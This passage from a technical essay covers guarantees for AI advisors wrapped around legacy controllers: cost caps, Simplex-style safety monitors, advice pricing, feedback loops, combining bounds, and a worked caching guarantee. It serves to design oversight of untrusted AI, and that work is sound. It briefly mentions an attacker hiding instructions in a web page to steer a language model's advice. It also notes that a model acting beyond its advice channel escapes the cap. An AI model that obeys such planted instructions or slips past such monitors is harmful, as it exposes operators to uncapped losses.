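| September to December 2019 | 1,602 | 1,489 | −7% |
| February to May 2020 | 766 | 840 | +10% |
| May to August 2021 | 1,540 | 1,951 | +27% |

The wrapper lost a little when conditions resembled the training data and gained more after they changed. But the comparison leaves out the legacy controller on its own, which may have done even better than the wrapper in 2021. If so, dropping the AI would have been best. The simulation also violated one of the theorem's assumptions, because cars arrive even when the system is at rest.

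### Protect a safe range instead of a budget

Engineers of safety-critical systems often use runtime assurance instead of trying to bound how badly an untrusted controller can perform. The untrusted controller runs without restriction until a monitor detects that it could push the system out of a safe range. The monitor then switches to a simpler controller that the engineers have verified. The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s.

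The monitor has to act before the system reaches the boundary. Suppose the server hall must never be more than 10 degrees above target. The cooling system can raise or lower the temperature by at most 3 degrees an hour, and jobs add between 0 and 2 degrees an hour. In the worst case, the AI heats the hall at full power during a heavy load, which adds 5 degrees in an hour. Full cooling lowers the temperature by at least 1 degree an hour under any load. If the monitor checks once an hour, it can let the AI act as long as the hall is at most 5 degrees above target. Above that, the verified controller takes over and cools the hall.

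This protection needs no forecast, trust parameter or knowledge of OPT, and it holds for any AI. It depends on the stated limits for the cooling system and the jobs, just as the cost bounds depend on their constants. Engineers must also verify the backup controller and the monitor, but they don't need to verify the AI.

Simplex doesn't limit costs. If jobs add 1 degree an hour, an AI could keep the hall 5 degrees above target forever without triggering the monitor. The cost would be 27 an hour, compared with 6 under the legacy controller.

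A cost bound doesn't keep the hall within the safe range either. With the same jobs, letting the hall rise to 14 degrees and bringing it back adds about 800 to the legacy controller's cost. A wrapper with a 10% loss allowance would build up that much slack after matching the legacy controller for about eight weeks, and could then let the hall overheat without violating its guarantee.

An operator who needs both kinds of protection can put the monitor above the cost-bounded wrapper. With RCL, the reserve already covers a return to the legacy action, so a takeover by the legacy controller stays within the cost limit. The bound doesn't include the cost of a takeover by a different backup controller.

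### Simulated and real equipment

All the tests in this section, including Li's from 2025, were simulations, though some used recorded weather or charging data. The simulated systems had known equations and working sensors, so the tests don't show how well the bounds hold when an operator has to estimate the constants.

Reports on real equipment tend to give savings without such bounds. Rutten and colleagues cite Google's data centres, where DeepMind reported in 2016 that its AI had cut the cooling bill by 40%. This is good evidence that an AI can improve on a working cooling system, but it doesn't show how large the loss could be if the AI's advice is bad. The hardware tests by Wendl and colleagues are an exception, though their guarantee covers only the expected cost.

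## State what the guarantee covers in the deployed system

A wrapper can stay within its proven bound and still cost the organisation more than it agreed to, because the proof covers only one component, one form of advice and one kind of cost. Zhao and colleagues point out that the proof usually leaves out the price of the advice and the effects of one component on another, and that the error a smoothness bound depends on may be impossible to observe.

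### The price of the advice

Take a cache with a million requests a day, of which even the optimum misses 100,000. Suppose the advisor runs on every request and each call costs as much as 0.02 misses. Zhao and colleagues propose adding the cost of the calls to the algorithm's cost and leaving OPT as it is. The ratio then rises by

0.02 · 1,000,000 / 100,000 = 0.2.

When calls are counted, a wrapper that makes the same evictions as the optimum has a ratio of 1.2, so it can't achieve a consistency of exactly 1. The same calls add more to the ratio when caching works well. If the optimum missed only 20,000 requests, they would add 1. A deployer can't just add 0.2 to a published cap, because the input with the worst ratio may have a different optimum or a different number of calls.

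The cost of calling the advisor can use up the whole loss allowance relative to the legacy system. If LRU misses 150,000 of these requests, the calls cost 13% of the legacy system's total, which exceeds a 10% allowance if the advisor's evictions are no better than LRU's. With perfect advice, the total cost would still be lower than LRU's, at 120,000 compared with 150,000.

Calling the advisor once per miss instead of once per request lowers the surcharge in this example from 0.2 to 0.02. Im, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Parsimonious Learning-Augmented Caching*, designed caching algorithms that use few predictions. Abdel Sadek and Eliáš (2024), in *Algorithms for Caching and MTS with reduced number of predictions*, did the same for caching and metrical task systems.

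Counting calls to the predictor can still miss some of the resources it uses. Chen and colleagues, who built the GPU cache for language-model servers, chose a small predictor that runs on the CPU. It scores 10,000 eviction candidates in under 10 milliseconds, while users wait from hundreds of milliseconds to several seconds for the first word, so its delay hardly matters. They rejected neural predictors such as Parrot partly because these occupy GPU memory that the cache needs. A caching theorem takes the cache size as given, so its guarantee doesn't cover the loss from having a smaller cache.

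For a one-off decision, the worst case also depends on when the forecast is bought. Drygala, Nagarajan and Svensson (2023), in *Online Algorithms with Costly Predictions*, consider the skier with B = 100 who can buy a forecast for 20. They assume the forecast is correct. If the skier buys it at the start and the season lasts 10 days, the skier pays 30 instead of 10. Waiting avoids paying for a forecast in very short seasons but adds rent in long ones. Buying the forecast after about 35 days of renting balances these two worst cases and gives a worst ratio of about 1.56, compared with 2 for the break-even rule. By their formula, a forecast that costs more than about half the price of the skis isn't worth buying.

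Past data can also show that a forecast isn't worth its price. If seasons average 100 days with a standard deviation of 30, a skier who always buys on the first day pays at most 15 more than the optimum on average. Even a perfect forecast can't save more than that, so a price of 20 is too high.

### Errors that come to light late or never

A robustness cap holds even if nobody sees the advisor's errors, but operators need to see them to tune the trust parameter and decide when to switch the advisor off. Samani and Atkeson (2026) note in *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* that a system observes outcomes only for the advice it uses or checks. An operator therefore won't notice if the advisor gets worse after they stop checking it, or if a weak advisor improves after they stop using it.

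Their remedy is to keep checking a random sample. With 10,000 pieces of advice a month and a 2% sample, an increase in the error rate from 2% to 10% raises the expected number of errors found from 4 to 20, which is hard to overlook. If some cases are more likely to be checked than others, the operator weights each result by the inverse of that chance, so an error found at a 2% checking rate counts as 50.

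The checker has to be better than the advisor. In one experiment that Samani and Atkeson describe, GPT-4 judged 100 plans for stacking blocks and accepted 38 of the 45 invalid ones. An average error rate also hides rare large errors, which a cap is meant to limit.

No monitor can react to an outcome before it arrives. If the result of a decision arrives after 30 days and the system makes 1,000 decisions a day, it will make 30,000 more decisions before the first bad result comes in. The cap has to keep the total loss across all 30,000 acceptable.

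### Advice that shapes its own record

Suppose a bakery's legacy rule is to bake 100 loaves a day, and customers want 100. An advisor forecasts sales of 60. The bakery bakes 60 and records 60 sales, so the forecast looks perfect. A model retrained on these records will forecast 60 again, because they don't include the 40 lost sales.

The field that studies such feedback is called performative prediction. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, prove that a broad class of learning algorithms settles into a stable state, possibly a random mixture of models, in which the predictions look optimal on the data they helped to create. This is reassuring about runaway feedback, but it does not rule out large losses, since the bakery is in such a stable state and loses 40% of its sales.

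Better accuracy statistics wouldn't reveal the problem. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a learner can shape events and still make calibrated predictions of them. The paper measures a predictor by its error on the outcomes it brings about. The bakery's forecast has no error on that measure, because it tracks accuracy rather than sales.

The same feedback can distort a comparison with the legacy system, so a bound "on the same input" is of little use when the advisor has changed the input. If the bakery replays its old rule on the new records, the rule appears to waste 40 loaves a day, and the AI appears to have saved them.

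Letting the legacy rule decide on a few randomly chosen days would expose the error. If it decides on 5% of days, the bakery will have about 18 days a year on which it sells 100 loaves. The risk is small because the organisation already knows how the legacy rule performs.

### Adding up the costs of several components

Organisations often run several wrappers at once. Suppose one manages a cache and another schedules the jobs that read from it, with robustness ratios of 2 and 3, and the total cost is the sum of their costs. Zhao and colleagues give a sufficient condition for combining such bounds. The deployer needs a number β, at most 1, for which

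OPT of the whole system ≥ β · (sum of the components' separate optima).

The whole system's ratio is then at most the largest component ratio divided by β. If the largest component ratio is 3 and the separate optima add up to twice the system optimum, β is 1/2 and the bound is 3/(1/2) = 6.

The separate optima can sum to more than the system optimum because each component's optimum depends on the other component's decisions. Poor evictions slow the jobs down, which raises the cost of even a perfect scheduler. With a system optimum of 100 and separate optima of 100 each, the total cost is at most 2 · 100 + 3 · 100 = 500, a ratio of 5. The ratio approaches 6 only if the scheduler's optimum makes up nearly all of the combined 200. If the separate optima added up to exactly 100, the bound would be 3. Any additive terms also add up.

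Each component's bound must also hold regardless of what the other components have done so far. Many randomised guarantees assume that the input doesn't depend on the wrapper's random draws. If a slow cache changes the order of jobs, which changes the next requests, the cache's guarantee may not apply even though each component's proof is correct.

Caps relative to legacy systems are easier to add together. If each wrapper costs at most 1.1 times its legacy system on the same input, the total is at most 1.1 times the sum of those legacy costs, without β. But the old scheduler's cost is measured here with the new cache in place. If the new cache raises that cost by 20%, the new scheduler may cost 1.1 · 1.2 = 1.32 times what scheduling cost the organisation before.

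### Chains of components

When one component's output is the next one's input, the component ratios alone don't bound the ratio of the whole system. Suppose one program sorts parcels into vans as quickly as possible, and a second then plans the shortest routes. Two ways of sorting tie for fastest. One groups the parcels by district, and the vans drive 50 kilometres in total. The other mixes the districts, and even the best routes total 500 kilometres. If the sorting program mixes the districts, both programs are optimal by their own measures, with a ratio of 1, but the vans drive ten times as far as necessary. With a larger delivery area, that factor could be arbitrarily large.

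To bound the final cost of a chain, the deployer has to know by what factor each stage can raise the lowest possible cost of the next. Zhao and colleagues multiply these factors by the last stage's ratio. With three stages, factors of 1.5 and 1.2, and a last ratio of 2, the final cost is at most 3.6 times the first stage's optimum. The ratios of the first two stages aren't in this formula and help only if someone can use them to prove that the factors hold.

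Forecast errors carry over in a similar way. Suppose one model forecasts computing load and another uses that forecast to predict temperature. If each unit of error in the load forecast shifts the temperature forecast by at most 3 degrees, and the second model can add up to 1 degree of error, then a load error of 2 units can produce a temperature error of up to 7 degrees. The deployer has to evaluate the controller's smoothness bound at an error of 7 degrees, even if the temperature model is accurate to within 1 degree when tested separately.

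### Language models as advisors

The ski rental algorithm takes a number of days as its forecast, so a deployed system must define how to convert a language model's answer, such as "looks like a long winter", into a number and what to do when it can't. If every unreadable answer sends the skier to the break-even rule, the cap of 3 at λ = 1/2 holds for anything the model writes. The consistency of 1.5 still depends on the number being right, and a mistake in reading the text counts as a forecast error.

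The cap covers only advice that arrives through this channel. It holds even if an attacker controls the number of days by hiding instructions in a web page. If the model can also place orders or change settings itself, the cap does not cover the damage those actions can cause.

A model's stated confidence cannot replace a tested probability. Zhao and colleagues explain that the likelihood a model assigns to its words may not match the chance that its answer is correct. Asking the model the same question several times measures only how consistent its answers are. Asking other models may not help much, since they can share the same errors. In a study of molecule design that Samani and Atkeson cite, every model tested underestimated the same quantity.

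Calibration against known answers can provide a real probability. Samani and Atkeson describe KnowNo, a robot planner in which a language model scores possible next actions. KnowNo uses conformal prediction, introduced earlier for intervals, to select a set of actions that includes the correct one with a chosen probability. If the set contains only one action, the robot carries it out; otherwise, it asks the user. This limits how often the robot fails, provided new instructions resemble those used for calibration.

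A limit calibrated by testing a model applies only to that model, so the designers have to calibrate again after an update. A bound that holds for arbitrary advice still holds after the update, though the chosen λ may not suit the new model.

### Proved bounds for language-model advice

*Augmented Hypothesis Testing with Persona-Based LLM Simulations* (Benomar, Al Marjani and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound that holds for arbitrary advice. A company wants to know which of two versions of a web page works better, and language models playing the part of customers predict the winner. The test uses only that one bit of advice. The standard two-sided test looks for a difference in either direction and has a 5% chance of a false alarm. The new test divides the 5% unevenly in favour of the predicted winner. The chance of a false alarm stays at 5% even if the prediction is worthless.

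Bad advice can reduce the test's power, its chance of detecting a real difference. The paper's parameter grows with trust in the advice, while the λ used here shrinks. A wrong prediction leaves at least a share λ of the standard test's power, and a right one gives at least 1 − λ/2 of the power of a test that looks only in the correct direction. At λ = 1/2, the test divides its 5% significance level into 3.75% for the predicted direction and 1.25% for the other. If the standard test would detect a difference 80% of the time, the new one detects it about 85% of the time when the prediction is right and 71% when it is wrong, though the theorem guarantees only 40% in the second case. The guarantee is relative to the legacy method, and the company can replace the language model without a new proof.

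Other results depend on assumptions about the model. In *Learning-Augmented Moment Estimation on Time-Decay Models*, Nagawanshi, Panthangi and colleagues (2026) estimate statistics of long data streams using little memory, with an advisor that recognises the most frequent items. For one statistic and 100 million different items, the advisor reduces the memory required from the order of 10,000 units to the order of 100, ignoring smaller factors. The advisors in the experiments included ChatGPT and Gemini, but Zhao and colleagues point out that the experiments don't prove that either model recognises frequent items reliably enough on every stream. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) found few strong guarantees for bandit problems, and some of the bounds it reviews depend heavily on the quality of the model's prior knowledge.

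A system's theoretical guarantee may not cover the version used in practice. Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan (2026), in *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning*, built a controller that requests advice only when the estimated benefit, minus a safety margin, exceeds the cost of the call. The margin that satisfied their theorem was so large that the controller never requested advice. With a smaller margin estimated from data, it made about 80 calls instead of 3,400 and slightly improved the results on one of two simulated tasks. The theorem doesn't cover that smaller margin. Requesting advice at every step gave worse results than never requesting it.

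Many deployed systems rely on hard limits instead. In *Let the Agent Steer* (2026), a language model adjusts a ranking system. The code lets it at most double or halve a penalty weight in each round and keeps the weight within fixed limits, for example 1,000 and 80,000. The paper concludes that the model cannot destabilise the system. But the model could still move a weight from 1,000 to 80,000 in seven rounds, and the code limits the settings, not the loss they cause. An operator would still have to measure the loss under the worst permitted setting.

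An average gain doesn't limit how much worse the advisor can do on a single problem. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), a language model that could override a classical ordering rule scored 21% higher than the rule alone over 1,320 test problems. Feeding the model's estimates into the rule helped less. But letting the model override the rule gave it the final decision, so nothing capped its loss on any one problem.

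An operator can avoid live advice altogether by having the model write a fixed rule in code once. *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms* (2026) found that a single query could produce code that worked across a class of inventory or product-selection problems, including new instances. Like the AI-written schedulers discussed earlier, the code has no worst-case bound of its own, but operators can test it on old records.

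### When the fallback decays

A cap relative to the legacy system stays valid as that system gets worse, but it permits higher and higher costs. If the legacy system costs 1 million a year and the allowance is 10%, the wrapper may cost 1.1 million. If nobody retunes the old rules and their cost on the current workload rises to 1.3 million, the wrapper may cost 1.43 million. An organisation that kept the old system would probably have maintained it, so the fair comparison is with a maintained copy. The business case has to include the cost of maintaining that copy.

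Pokou's allocation rule shows how quickly the protection can disappear. With full weight on the fallback, its guaranteed share of the best possible reward is

1 − 2 · (fallback's average error) / (average best reward).

If the best reward averages 0.8, the bound guarantees 87.5% of the optimum when the error is 0.05, 50% when it is 0.2, and none when it is 0.4.

A fallback that learns can get worse because of the advice itself. Shihab and colleagues point out that advice changes which situations the fallback learns from, so a guarantee for the fallback on its own doesn't necessarily hold when it runs with advice. In a small test problem, the fallback's total loss grew almost in proportion to time inside the wrapper, and clearly more slowly when it ran alone.

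The fallback must also be able to take over from whatever state the AI leaves the system in. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) accepts an action as safe only if the fallback controller can keep the system safe from every state that might follow. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (2026) chooses at every step whether the learned policy or the fallback acts, to preserve the fallback's proven ability to reach its goal. Both methods need a fallback whose working range is known. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) notes that systems built on large general-purpose models typically have neither a known working range nor a verified fallback with defined switching conditions.

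How hard it is to return to the legacy system depends on the problem. A cache can go back to LRU at any time, with at most one extra miss for each item it can hold. A server hall at 35 degrees may be outside the range in which anyone has run the old controller. An expired licence, or servers that now do other work, can also get in the way. Running the legacy system live on randomly chosen days tests for all of these problems and also produces the unbiased records that the bakery lacked.

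### A completed guarantee statement

The following example is for the cache with a million requests a day, with room for 1,000 items. The wrapper is a simple construction that doesn't come from a published paper:

1. Keep a list of the items LRU would be holding, and count its misses.
2. Count the wrapper's own cost, which is its misses plus 0.02 for each call to the advisor. It makes one call per miss.
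3. Follow the advisor as long as the next miss and call would keep this cost within 1.1 times LRU's misses so far, plus 1,000.
4. Otherwise, evict by LRU and make no more calls until midnight.

When the wrapper stops using the advisor, its miss count is within the limit in step 3. From then on, it has at most 1,000 more misses than LRU, because both caches hold the same items once requests for 1,000 different items have arrived. Its total for the day is therefore at most 1.1 times LRU's misses, plus 2,000.

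| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | LRU on the same day's requests, with the same cache size |
| Allowance | 10%, including the price of the advisor's calls, for any advice |
| Additive term | 2,000 misses a day, or 1.3% of LRU's usual 150,000 |
| Horizon | midnight to midnight, with no carry-over of savings |
| Largest cost on a usual day | 167,000, compared with 150,000 for LRU |
| Assumptions | requests don't depend on what the cache holds; all items have the same size and cost the same to fetch; a call costs at most 0.02 misses; the simulation of LRU is correct; an invalid answer leads to an LRU eviction |
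| Monitored signals | actual misses, simulated LRU misses, calls, invalid answers, response times, model version |
| Rollback for the day | the limit in step 3, or any failure of the simulation |
| Rollback until review | two days in any 30 on which the wrapper reaches the limit |
| Fallback maintenance | one randomly chosen day a month on LRU alone |
| Not covered | savings; the timing of misses within the day; which customers they affect; the cost of the simulation and of retraining; customers who leave because of slow responses |

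The thresholds for review and the monthly test are management decisions, and the proof does not depend on them. A new model version does not need a new proof, but the team should first run it on live requests without letting it act, to check its response times and share of invalid answers.

As in the cooling example, unused slack builds up over the day. If the wrapper has 20% fewer misses than LRU for the first 22 hours, it can miss every request for about an hour without reaching the limit. If the database behind the cache can't handle that, the team needs a separate hourly limit. The 1,000 misses allowed for the return to LRU would then count against a single hour, and LRU usually has only about 6,250 misses an hour.
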